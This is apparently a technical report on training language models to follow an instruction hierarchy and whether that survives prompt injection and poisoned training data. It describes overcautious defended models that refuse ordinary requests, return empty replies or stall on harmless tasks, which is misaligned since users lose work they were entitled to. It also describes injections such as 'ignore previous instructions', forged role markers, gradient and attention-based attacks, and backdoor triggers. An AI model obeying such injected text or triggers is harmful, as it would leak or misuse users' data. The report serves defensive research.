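# Can a learned privilege hierarchy survive adversaries who influence training data?

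## What is a privilege hierarchy, and which parts of it could an attacker control?

A privilege hierarchy ranks the sources of the text a language model receives. When instructions from two sources conflict, the ranking determines which one the model should follow. Some of the text comes from the company that builds a product on the model, some from the person using the product, and a growing share from web pages, documents and other programs, whose writers may be unknown to both. Developers want the model to take orders from the company and the user, but not from this outside material. They train the model on examples to follow the ranking, and special markers in its input indicate who wrote each part. An attacker can try to forge the markers, corrupt the training examples, or both.

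OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, sets out one such ranking in detail. Root rules, which nobody can override in conversation, rank highest. They are followed by system messages from OpenAI, messages from the developer (the customer who builds the application), messages from the user, and guidelines, which are defaults that context alone can displace. Tool output, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of prompt injection, reports that other vendors publish broadly similar tiers but disagree about where the model's own earlier turns belong.

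### An email assistant reads its mail

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI paper, proposed training models to follow such a ranking. It describes an email assistant with functions to read, send and forward messages, which the developer lists in the opening message. A user asks for the latest email, the assistant calls the read function, and the text comes back as tool output. The email is from Bob, who would like to meet at 10am. It also contains an order to ignore previous instructions and forward every email in the inbox to Bob's address, which an assistant without a working hierarchy would obey.

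This is prompt injection, which means placing an instruction in untrusted text (text from a source with no authority to instruct the model) so that the model carries it out. Bob needs only an address to write to, not access to the user's account, the model or the company that runs it. Damianakis and Psounis cite a similar real case, EchoLeak, an exploit that extracted data from the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot without the victim having to click on anything.

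In their formal version, the model's input is a triple ⟨*s*, *u*, *d*⟩: a system prompt *s*, a user message *u*, and data *d*, such as retrieved documents and tool output. The model should follow *s* and *u* and treat *d* purely as content. An attacker embeds some text *x* in *u* (direct injection) or in *d* (indirect injection, as in Bob's case), and looks for the *x* that makes success most probable. Researchers measure that probability as the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. A jailbreak overlaps with injection but targets the model's safety training, to obtain content that the model learned to refuse. It can work even when there is no developer or user instruction to override.

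Under the *Model Spec*, the assistant should first have collected candidate instructions, which are those in the spec itself and those in unquoted text from system, developer and user messages. Bob's order is not a candidate. The assistant should then have dropped any candidates that conflict with a higher level or that a later message at the same level has replaced. However, a higher-level instruction can delegate authority to untrusted text, so if the user had written "do whatever Bob asks in his last email", Bob's requests would count. The correct treatment of the same email therefore depends on what the user meant, and a rule based only on where a sentence came from cannot fully determine it. Wallace and colleagues similarly note that a model that never followed any instruction in lower-privilege input would be safe from injection but much less useful.

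### From messages to tokens

The application stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and some content. The application, never the model, sets each role. At this stage it is clear who wrote what, because ordinary software has put Bob's email into a message with the role "tool". The problem arises at the next step, because the network does not accept a list of messages.

A language model accepts a single sequence of tokens. A token is a word or piece of a word with a numerical id in a fixed vocabulary, and a program called the tokenizer converts text into ids and back. The model replaces each id with a learned vector and uses all the vectors to compute a probability for every possible next token. To turn a list of messages into one sequence, the application uses a chat template, a set of rules that joins the messages and inserts role markers to show where each message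 starts and who sent it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, prints one such template, a short script that loops over the messages, wraps each in markers with the name of its role, and finally opens an assistant turn so that the most likely continuation is a reply. Hugging Face's guide for programmers, *Chat templates*, describes the result as "still just a sequence of tokens".

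Most current role markers are or include reserved tokens, vocabulary entries that only the template is supposed to insert. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) says Qwen uses them because a model may struggle to tell markers from normal text when the markers are ordinary words, such as "human:" in an earlier format. Reserved tokens do not appear in the pretraining text, so they start with no other meaning. *Gemma* (2024), on Google's open models, describes the same arrangement, as does *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026) for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, where special tokens delimit every message.

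Reserving tokens for role markers works only if the software enforces the reservation. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Qwen3 models, where the marker that opens a turn is twelve characters long. A tokenizer can encode those characters as one reserved token or as six ordinary ones, and both decode to the same text. Bob can type the twelve characters into his email. He cannot choose which encoding the network receives, because the tokenizer runs on the server, but the server's operator may not have chosen it either and may have left a default in place. A model may also have learned to respond to look-alike markers, which are ordinary tokens that imitate a role marker.

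After the template and the tokenizer have run, everything the model does comes from one function:

$$p_\theta(t_{n+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_n)$$

Here $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are the tokens so far and $\theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The roles exist only in the tokens and the rule about which role wins exists only in the weights, with no separate input for authority. A reserved token enters the computation as a vector, just as an ordinary word does. It affects which text the model obeys only because, in the training examples, obedience followed text behind one marker and not text behind another. Any other pattern that correlated with obedience in those examples, such as tone or position, could gain some of the same influence.

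### What a processor does differently

Wallace and colleagues borrow their idea of privilege from operating systems. They write that without a hierarchy, a model treats every instruction as if it ran in "kernel mode", in which a program may do anything the machine can do. The comparison explains the goal well but is a less reliable guide to the mechanism.

On an ordinary computer, the mode is conceptually a single bit in a processor register. *The Kernel Abstraction*, a chapter of an operating-systems textbook, explains that in user mode the processor checks that a program has permission to execute each instruction before executing it. The program cannot write to the mode bit, and it can gain privilege only through a system call, which hands control to operating-system code at a fixed location. Under the specification of RISC-V, an open processor design, a forbidden operation raises an exception,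 and control normally passes to more privileged code. The check blocks privileged instructions in user mode however an attacker writes the program.

No such check applies to Bob's email. The label "tool output" travels in the same stream as his text, the network weighs both together, and if it weighs them wrongly, it raises no exception. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that phone networks once had the same problem. They carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. Engineers fixed this with a new signalling system that had a separate channel for commands. The equivalent for databases is parameterised queries, which pass a user's input to the database engine in a form that it can never interpret as a command.

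Language models have no equivalent yet, and there is an argument that they never will. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that training a model to prefer instructions over data only adds a distinction on top of a technology that does not itself separate the two. He would treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged component that outsiders can trick into misusing its privileges, and would limit the damage with ordinary code around it. This argument, based on how the models work, gives good reason to doubt that the failure rate will reach zero, but how far above zero it stays has to be measured.

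### Where the ranking enters the weights

Developers build a model in stages, each starting from the weights that the previous one produced, and the ranking arrives late.

In pretraining, the first stage, the network learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the web. The result is a base model, which can continue a document but does not reliably behave as an assistant. *Olmo 3* (2025), an unusually open account of how one family of models was built, reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, followed by 100 billion of "midtraining" on chosen material and another 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text the model can handle.

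Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example conversations that contain the reply the developer wants. In preference training, it is given pairs of replies, one better than the other, and shifts towards the better one. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own replies and the training process rewards the good ones. A reply may count as good because people preferred it or, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes of mathematics and code, because its result is verifiably correct. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline in this order, but *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a last round of supervised fine-tuning on an already post-trained model, to fill gaps its developers found when evaluating it.

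Hierarchy training, meaning any training intended to make a model follow the ranking, is part of post-training and can use any of its stages. Wallace and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. StruQ uses supervised fine-tuning, SecAlign uses preference training, and OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) uses reinforcement learning. Role markers also get most of their meaning during post-training. The model therefore usually learns the ranking from a small part of the data, late in training, in addition to whatever it learned in pretraining. The boundary between pretraining and post-training has become less clear, though, since the later base-model stages of *Olmo 3* already include material meant to prepare the model for following instructions.

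### Five levels of access

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) sorts attackers by what they can control. Four of its types matter for the privilege hierarchy because they control external content, training data, fine-tuning, or the files in the supply chain. The survey's training-data attacker covers both pretraining and post-training, which differ enough that this report counts them separately, making five levels. The level numbers are labels and don't rank attackers by strength. Someone who can retrain the weights can do more than someone who plants web pages, but far fewer people have that access.

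**Level 1** is text that the model reads at run time. Bob attacks at this level. He controls the characters of one email, but not the developer's message, the user's request, the list of tools or the server's settings. In the formula, he supplies some of the *t*'s and does not change θ.

At levels 2 and 3 the attacker influences θ by poisoning, which means placing chosen examples in the training data to change how the trained model behaves. Poisoning may make the model worse at ranking sources in general, or it may create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, a backdoored email assistant could ignore the orders in thousands of test emails but obey those in an email that contains an odd phrase.

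At **Level 2**, the attacker controls some of the post-training examples. They might contribute to a public collection of conversations that a developer later mixes in. The developer applies the chat template to these examples before training, so the attacker's text can end up between genuine role markers, in the same format that hierarchy training uses, and teach the model to violate the hierarchy.

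At **Level 3**, the attacker controls some of the pretraining documents. Anyone who can publish a web page might be able to do this, but their influence on the finished model is less direct. The documents are normally plain text without real role markers, they are mixed with trillions of other tokens, and all of post-training comes afterwards.

**Level 4** is the tokenizer and chat template that people download along with an open model's weights. Both affect what input the network receives, and the template is a small program. An attacker who alters these files can change which marker goes in front of Bob's email without changing the weights, so inspecting the weights would not reveal the change.

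**Level 5** is later fine-tuning. Companies often train a finished model further on their own data, or load an add-on set of weights (an adapter) from someone else. An attacker who supplies the data or the adapter can plant a backdoor or weaken the ranking. Training on harmless data can also weaken the ranking, because it changes the weights that hold it.

### What it would mean to survive

A hierarchy can hold in one test and fail in another, so "survive" needs three readings.

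Normal behaviour is the mildest test. The model receives everyday requests and plain, unoptimised conflicts between sources. It passes if it follows the right source and still does its job, so an assistant that refuses to read any email fails.

Good behaviour is harder to maintain under adaptive attack, where the attacker knows the defence and designs or searches for an input that beats it. An attacker who can try many times may succeed even if the attack success rate (ASR) per attempt is low. If each email has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of a hundred emails works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

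The third reading is how the model behaves when a hidden trigger is present. Testing this requires comparing the ASR with and without the trigger, and a much higher ASR with the trigger is the signature of a backdoor. A researcher who planted the trigger can measure both, but a developer who only suspects there is one can usually measure only the ASR without it, which looks fine even if the model has a backdoor.

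| The attacker controls | Normal behaviour survives if | It survives adaptive attack if | It survives a trigger if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Text read at run time | the assistant reports Bob's email and does not obey it | rewriting the email many times does not help Bob | no trigger exists, unless someone planted it at another level |
| 2. Some post-training examples | the model ranks sources as well as one trained on clean data | injection is no easier than on the clean model | tool text still has no authority when the trigger appears |
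| 3. Some pretraining documents | the same holds once post-training is over | the same holds once post-training is over | post-training has removed the planted behaviour |
| 4. Tokenizer and template | every message gets the marker of its true role | no message content turns into a reserved token | no input makes the template relabel or add text |
| 5. Later fine-tuning | the ranking is intact after the new training | ASR is no higher than before | the new training adds no trigger and revives no old one |

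Attackers can also combine levels, and they normally have to when they use a backdoor in the weights. An attacker who planted the trigger during training must still get it into the model's input at run time. If the model is an assistant that reads mail from strangers, the attacker can do this by sending one email.

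## How are models taught which inputs carry authority, and how well does it work with clean data?

Measuring the harm from poisoned data requires knowing how well the hierarchy holds when nobody has tampered with the training. In all the published methods, researchers build examples in which instructions from two sources conflict, then train the model to follow the source with more authority. The methods differ mainly in where the conflicts come from and how the training scores a reply.

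### Replies that leave the intruder out

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo with a method that is now dated but set the pattern for later work. They call a lower-level instruction aligned if it fits the goals of the level above, as when a customer asks a car-sales chatbot to speak Spanish. An instruction is misaligned if it works against those goals (a request to sell a car for one dollar) or is unrelated to them (a request to explain the Navier-Stokes equation). The training data contained both kinds so that the model would not learn to ignore all lower-level instructions.

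To make aligned examples, the researchers had a language model write compound requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split them into parts. They placed the parts at different levels, so the developer might ask for the poem and the user might ask for it to be in Spanish. They then trained the model to reply as it would have if the whole request had been in a single system message. For misaligned examples, they trained the model to reply as if it had never seen the lower-level instruction, or to refuse where no such reply made sense. For web browsing, they used reinforcement learning to train a separate model to write injections that confused the original model, and planted these in search results. They treated every instruction in a search result as misaligned.

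Training on the hierarchy examples raised robustness by up to 63% compared with a model that had similar fine-tuning without them. The largest gain was in keeping the system message secret. Resistance to jailbreaks rose by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The trained model did worse on two sets of harmless inputs: questions about its system message, and innocent requests worded like jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues expected more data to fix this over-refusal, but they thought powerful attacks would probably still succeed.

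The method uses the role markers that the chat template already inserts as delimiters and assumes they are correct. Other models generate most of its data, including the conflicts and many of the target replies. For tasks such as summarising, a GPT-4 grader also discards examples in which the injection fooled the model writing the target. The method therefore depends on those models being trustworthy and competent.

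### A training example in StruQ

Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ* (short for "structured queries"), reduced the ranking to two levels, a trusted prompt and untrusted data, and published both recipe and code, so outsiders could attack it in detail. One of StruQ's two components is a front end, which is ordinary software. It receives the prompt and the data separately from the application and joins them with delimiters made from five reserved tokens: one to open a delimiter, one to close it, and one each for "instruction", "input" and "response". It first deletes from the data any text that would turn into one of these tokens. It also deletes double hash marks, because they resembled the opening token closely enough to work in some attacks. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, since removing one string can join the text on either side of it into another.

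The other component is a fine-tuned model. The training is easiest to follow on an example from Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, a paper on StruQ's successor with the same first author, Sizhe Chen. Take a record from a public collection of instructions and answers. The instruction asks for a Python function for the provided task, the data are "Determine whether a number is prime", and the answer is a function that does so. Now draw another record at random. It asks "Do dinosaurs exist?" and its answer is that dinosaurs are extinct. Paste the dinosaur question onto the end of the first record's data and call the resulting input $x$. The target, $y_w$, is still the Python function, and StruQ minimises the usual supervised loss:

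$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{StruQ}} = -\log p_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The loss is small when the model gives the function a high probability. The target doesn't answer the question about dinosaurs, so over thousands of such examples the model learns to ignore instructions that come after the data delimiter. Half of the records stay clean to keep the model useful, and a quarter get a plain injection like this one. In the last quarter, a fake answer and imitation delimiters come before the injected question, so that the question looks like the start of a new task. Records with no data part are left unchanged.

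The injected instructions are all harmless ones from the same collection, so nobody has to write malicious ones. The method assumes that each answer in the collection is an honest reply to its own instruction, that all untrusted text passes through the filter, and that only the front end can insert the reserved tokens. Those tokens are new to the model and need starting vectors. Chen and colleagues copied the vectors of the ordinary words and symbols that the tokens replace, because fine-tuning was too short to learn useful ones from scratch. Training then moves the copies away from the originals, and the distance matters when text contains look-alike markers.

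The tests used Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, open models with about seven billion weights each. The researchers took 208 tasks and, at the end of the data, where injections work best, planted an order to print one fixed word. The most effective handwritten attack, a fake answer followed by a new instruction between genuine delimiters, succeeded 96% of the time on undefended versions of both models and never on the StruQ versions. No handwritten attack succeeded more than 2% of the time on the StruQ versions. Attacks using slightly altered delimiters, which the filter misses, fell from 96% success to 1%, so the training adds protection beyond the filter. On a general test of answer quality, the StruQ version of Llama scored the same as the undefended version, and the StruQ version of Mistral scored about one point lower.

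### Adding the reply the model should not give

SecAlign starts from a gap in StruQ's loss, which makes the desired reply more likely but does little to make the attacker's reply less likely. This is because there are $V^L$ possible replies of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, and raising the probability of one has little effect on any particular other one. By contrast, in an image classifier with ten labels, raising the probability of the right label almost automatically lowers the probability of the wrong ones.

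Chen and colleagues therefore give the training a second reply to push down. In the example, this is $y_l$, "No, dinosaurs are extinct", which the collection already contains as the answer to the injected question. Building the triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$ takes only string concatenation and no human judgement. The training then minimises a loss called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which other researchers had developed to fit models to human preferences:

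$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SecAlign}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log r(y_w) - \log r(y_l)]\big), \qquad r(y) = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to reply $y$, and $p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under a frozen copy from before this training. Their ratio $r(y)$ is above 1 if training has made the reply more likely and below 1 if it has made it less likely. The difference between the two logarithms measures how much training has raised the probability of the Python function relative to that of the sentence about dinosaurs. The constant $\beta$, which SecAlign sets to 0.1, scales this difference. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and the loss approaches zero as that number approaches 1.

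At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0)$, about 0.69. Suppose training makes the dinosaur answer $e^{20}$ times less likely and leaves the probability of the function unchanged. The scaled margin is then 0.1 × 20 = 2, and the loss is about 0.13. The push on the weights has also fallen to about a quarter of its initial strength, so training slows as the margin grows.

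In experiments with Llama-7B, StruQ reduced the average log probability of the reply to the injection to about −140, and SecAlign reduced it to as low as −300 without affecting the desired replies. Handwritten attacks had no success against SecAlign on two stronger open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The best of three automated attacks, which search for effective wording, succeeded in 1% of cases on Mistral and 8% on Llama-3, compared with 27% and 45% for StruQ and 89% and 97% for the undefended models.

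SecAlign makes the same assumptions about delimiters as StruQ, including the filter, and at inference it needs the exact input format used in training. It also requires more from the data, because each record has two replies that must be labeled correctly. The formula uses only these labels to distinguish the legitimate reply, so if somebody swaps $y_w$ and $y_l$ in a record, the same training step teaches the model to obey the injection.

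### When the model learns the wrong rule

SecAlign's good results came from short question-and-answer tasks. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied it to larger models that call tools and browse the web, and their usefulness fell sharply. Part of the reason was that SecAlign had always put injections at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent's first turn, the last instruction is the user's request. A 70-billion-weight Llama model trained this way returned an empty reply when asked to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment.

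Meta SecAlign changes SecAlign in two ways. It puts 45% of the injections at the start of the data and 45% at the end, while the remaining 10% imitate a finished turn and must also go at the end. It also takes both replies from the undefended model, which answers the clean task to produce $y_w$ and the injected task alone to produce $y_l$. SecAlign used answers from an older model, so part of its training went into imitating that model's style.

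On AgentDojo, a set of office tasks with tools, moving the injections raised the share of harmless tasks that the model completed from 15.5% to 84.5%. Oddly, the undefended model completed only 59.8%. The attack success rate was 1.9%, against 14.7% without a defence. The source of the training answers affected security as well as usefulness. On InjecAgent, another agent benchmark, injections succeeded in 28.5% of cases when the model was trained on answers from GPT-5, a stronger model, against 0.5% when it was trained on its own answers. So clean, high-quality data can still produce a weak hierarchy if the answers don't suit the model, and an audit that looked only for wrong answers would not find the cause.

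Meta SecAlign adds a separate message type for untrusted text. The paper assumes that the application always labels untrusted text correctly, and that the library that builds the input never lets a message escape its role. An attacker may still write imitation markers, and the tests included some.

### Rewards that a program can check

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), published by OpenAI in March 2026, describes a set of reinforcement learning tasks and GPT-5-Mini-R, a model made by training GPT-5-Mini on them. OpenAI lists three problems with simply rewarding a model for following the right source. The model may fail because an instruction is hard, not because it followed the wrong source. If another model judges the replies, the judge makes mistakes. And a model can earn rewards by refusing anything that looks suspicious.

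The researchers first defined what the right source wants. Let $P_0$ be the set of all possible replies, and let $S_i$ be the replies that satisfy the instructions of the $i$-th source, counting down from the system message. The permitted set shrinks one source at a time:

$$P_i = P_{i-1} \cap S_i, \quad \text{or } P_i = P_{i-1} \text{ if no reply is in both sets}$$

If the developer allows only the answers "Yes" and "No" and the user asks for three paragraphs, no reply can satisfy both, so the developer's instruction takes precedence. If the user instead asks for a reply without an exclamation mark, the model can follow both instructions.

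Each training task puts a simple rule of this sort in a high-priority message and includes a short Python program that checks whether a reply obeys it. During training, an attacker model without safety guardrails writes the lower-priority message. The attacker tries a message on the current version of the model, checks the reply with the program and revises the message, until it stops or its budget runs out. The model being trained then answers the final message several times, the program scores each answer, and training makes the successful answers more likely. Because the attacker always works against the latest version, the conflicts get harder as the model improves.

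One family of tasks penalises needless refusal. For example, the high-priority message might give a password and say that it is not confidential, while the request for it looks like an attack, and the model fails if it refuses. When the researchers left this family out, average robustness rose slightly, from 0.941 to 0.957, so the model would have looked better if judged by robustness alone. But its score on over-refusal tests fell from 0.950 to 0.831, and its helpfulness on safety-related requests fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

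The method assumes that the checking programs are correct. The researchers tested these programs on sample replies and then reviewed them by hand. The method also assumes that hostile text arrives only in the lower-priority slot, after a correct role marker.

GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. It went from resisting 44% of the injections in OpenAI's internal set of attacks on agents to resisting 100%, and from 88% to 91% on the public CyberSecEval 2. Its robustness on one kind of conflict, between system and developer messages, stayed at 86%. GPT-5-Mini was a small model even when it was current, but it is a commercial model from a leading developer, whereas StruQ and SecAlign were tested on open models.

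The results also address much of the complaint about over-refusal from 2024. The model's score on harmless requests that resemble attacks rose from 0.79 to 1.00 on tasks similar to the training set and barely changed (0.91 to 0.90) on a set from elsewhere. The model did somewhat worse in ordinary conversation. The rate at which graders preferred its answers to those of o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and a score for users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. OpenAI's summary lists both scores under the heading "No capability regressions", which is accurate for the science and mathematics tests in the same table but not for these two scores.

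### Attackers who can search

Most of the good scores above come from attacks that somebody prepared in advance. Adaptive attacks are a harder test.

The standard tool for this is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). The attacker appends a short string (20 tokens in these tests) to the injected order. In each round, the search uses gradients to shortlist single-token replacements, tries several hundred, and keeps the one that makes the desired reply most probable. Computing gradients requires the model's weights, so an attacker can run GCG directly on an open model but not on one available only through a commercial interface. After 500 rounds, the string is usually gibberish.

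Chen and colleagues themselves ran GCG, a gradient search, against StruQ. It succeeded in 58% of cases on Llama-7B and 56% on Mistral-7B, compared with 97% and 99% without a defence. The 58% and 56% figures are the source of the common claim that gradient search succeeds against StruQ about 60% of the time. A different search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the injection in plain English, needs no gradients and succeeded in 9% of cases on Llama-7B and 36% on Mistral-7B. Many of its injections tied the attacker's order to the user's task. For example, when the user wanted directions to Hollywood, the injection asked the model to print the word the attacker wanted as a signal of arrival. StruQ's training injections came from random records, so the model had not been trained on injections connected to the user's task.

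SecAlign's 1% and 8% looked much better. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, suspected that GCG was a poor test of it. They compared GCG with a search that picked its replacements at random and found no significant difference, so the gradients were contributing almost nothing. They then built an attack, ASTRA, around the model's attention. When a model computes its next token, each of its attention heads distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens so far. ASTRA looks for a string that draws this weight onto the injected instruction, since a model that attends to only one instruction will tend to follow it. The attack ignores the three quarters of heads that least influence the desired reply, and ordinary GCG then refines the string it found.

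With the original 20 tokens, ASTRA succeeded against SecAlign in 75% of cases on Mistral and 20% on Llama-3. Adding five tokens before the injected order raised the Llama-3 rate to 57.5%, and adding fifteen raised it to 72.5%. An attacker who writes a web page or an email has no reason to stop at 20 or 35 tokens, so the 20% rate is little reassurance. Only 40 tasks were tested, so the 57.5% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Even plain GCG did better than in SecAlign's own tests, succeeding in 32.5% of cases on Mistral with 20 tokens, compared with the 1% that Chen and colleagues had reported for their strongest attack. Pandya and colleagues found that the random starting string greatly affects the result of a single run, which may explain some of that gap.

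In all of these tests, the injected instruction was to print one fixed word. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) instead used a variety of tasks, such as detecting spam, correcting grammar and answering exam questions. It scored each attack from 0 to 1 by how well the model performed the injected task. A handwritten attack combining several known tricks scored between 0.03 and 0.14 against StruQ and SecAlign. Some of that may be chance, because a model that gets a multiple-choice question wrong will sometimes give the answer to the injected one. GCG scored 0.80 and 0.88 against StruQ on the two benchmarks, and 0.24 and 0.72 against SecAlign. When the attack also framed the injection with ordinary tokens whose vectors lie closest to those of the reserved delimiters, StruQ failed every time and the scores against SecAlign rose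 to 0.46 and 0.88. To save time, the paper ran these searches on only 50 and 25 cases.

They also tested GPT-4o mini, the first OpenAI model reported to use the instruction hierarchy. The combined handwritten attack scored 0.68 and 0.75 against it. In the SecAlign paper, the same model followed only 1% of injections, but that test used a single injected instruction, a simpler attack, and data returned by a dummy tool. The hierarchy in this early commercial model could appear to work almost perfectly or to fail most of the time, depending on the test.

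The broadest study is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The team took 12 published defences, including StruQ and Meta SecAlign, and chose for each the attack they thought most likely to beat it. Their attacks all repeat a loop of proposing candidates, scoring them by the model's response, and using the scores to make better ones. The loop can use gradients, reinforcement learning, a genetic algorithm with a language model suggesting the mutations, or human attackers. Against StruQ, the team used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model to write text that goes in front of the data. Over 500 people took part in a separate online contest.

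The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The team judged none of the defences robust. Two of them only rearrange the prompt. One marks off parts of it with delimiters, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Ready-made attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

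Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence can be broken, not how much computing power it takes to break it. This is the right standard for a claim of security, but it is less informative about how often an ordinary attacker succeeds. A defence that makes an attack require a hundred times as much computing power can fail the test and still be worth having.

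*IH-Challenge*, which shares two authors with that study, tested something closer to this practical question. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people across the United States to attack the models, offered bounties for success, and let them revise their attempts. The attackers broke 36.2% of the tasks for GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% for the trained model, GPT-5-Mini-R, even though they averaged 52 attempts per task against the trained model, compared with 33 against GPT-5-Mini. Only 0.4% of individual attempts against GPT-5-Mini-R succeeded, so reporting success per attempt rather than per task would make it look about thirty times safer. Using the same model as a monitor to check replies for violations reduced the share of broken tasks to 7.1%. When the researchers trained an attacker model against a frozen copy of GPT-5-Mini-R, the attacker's success rate started low and kept climbing as training continued.

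| Cleanly trained model | Handwritten attacks | Attacks adapted by search or by people | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ, Llama-7B | 0–1% | 58% (GCG) | Chen and colleagues, StruQ paper |
| StruQ, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.03–0.10 | 0.80–0.88 (GCG), 1.00 with adapted delimiters | Jia and colleagues |
| SecAlign, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0% | 8% (best of three searches) | Chen and colleagues, SecAlign paper |
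| SecAlign, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | not tested | 20%, or 57.5% with five more tokens (ASTRA) | Pandya and colleagues |
| SecAlign, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.06–0.14 | 0.24–0.72 (GCG), 0.46–0.88 with adapted delimiters | Jia and colleagues |
| GPT-5-Mini-R | 0% on OpenAI's internal injection set | 11.7% of tasks (people), 7.1% with a monitor | Guo and colleagues |

Percentages in the table are shares of attacks or tasks, and decimals are Jia and colleagues' average scores. The internal injection set in the last row contains machine-generated attacks that stay fixed during the test.

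The effect of poisoned data should therefore be easiest to see under plain attacks, where a cleanly trained model almost never fails. When attackers can search using full access to the weights, small open models already fail so often that poisoning could hardly raise the failure rate. This is an inference from separate experiments, since none of these studies poisoned the training data.

### What the training costs

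SecAlign's original tests showed no loss of usefulness, but they compared each model's answers with those of an old OpenAI model that most newer ones beat easily. Jia and colleagues compared the defended models directly with the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A judge preferred the StruQ version's answers 21.6% of the time and the SecAlign version's 36.4% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the models were equally good. On the seven language tasks, the score fell from 0.65 to 0.54 with StruQ and to 0.48 with SecAlign.

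In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by measuring how far defensive training moves a model on harmless input. They had Gemma-4-12B-it, a model with 12 billion weights, answer 500 ordinary questions. They fed the same answers through versions with different defensive training and compared the next-token probabilities at each position using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. After a short run of 313 steps on the same 5,000 examples, StruQ-style supervised training had moved the model at least 44 times as far as their own method had, and SecAlign-style preference training about 30 times as far. The drift grew as those two kinds of training continued, and a developer who wants a stronger defence has an obvious reason to train longer. Dhouib and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the drift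 itself makes the model less useful.

They did find that defended models sometimes ask the user for information they could retrieve themselves. In one example, the user authorises a password change and asks the agent to complete it from start to finish. The site sends a verification code, which the agent can retrieve with its tools. The original model fetches the code and enters it, but the defended model stops and asks the user for it. Both supervised and preference training produced such failures, probably because their data contain many examples of tool output that the model must not act on and few of tool output that it should. Meta SecAlign's model had ignored whichever instruction came last. The rule learned here is subtler, but it too fits the training examples and not what the developers meant.

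RAISED addresses both problems by changing the target. A frozen copy of the model invents tool-using tasks, many of which require acting on something a tool returned. It solves them, and then writes injections to plant in the tool output. The model in training sees the same conversation either clean or with the injection, and in both cases has to reproduce the frozen copy's predictions from the clean version:

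$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau} \sum_{i} D_{\text{KL}}\left(q_i \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid h'_i)\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is one such conversation, $q_i$ is the set of next-token probabilities that the frozen copy gave at position $i$ in the clean conversation, and $h'_i$ is the text up to that point, with or without the injection. DPO only trains the model to make a good reply more likely relative to a bad one, whereas this loss trains it to match all of the frozen copy's next-token probabilities, so changing its behaviour on clean input cannot lower the loss.

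On AgentDojo with a Gemma model, RAISED reduced the attack success rate from 39.5% to 1.0% and lost one percentage point of performance on harmless tasks. SecAlign++, a version of SecAlign that also takes its preferred replies from the original model, was equally robust but lost seven points. Most of the loss in these tests therefore came from how the model was trained and could be avoided without giving up the hierarchy. Dhouib and colleagues tested only static attacks, which are written without reference to the defended model. StruQ and SecAlign also looked close to perfect against such attacks.

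## Can poisoned post-training examples override the hierarchy?

Poisoned post-training examples can override the hierarchy in small open models. In 2025, researchers in Singapore and Hong Kong hid 2,000 poisoned examples in a training set of 100,000, trained three models on it, and then gave the models clean hierarchy training. When that clean training used SecAlign, the models ignored almost every ordinary injection in the main test but obeyed about 98% of injections wrapped in a secret phrase. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test on a leading model, so how far the result applies to such models is unknown.

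### How an attacker reaches the data

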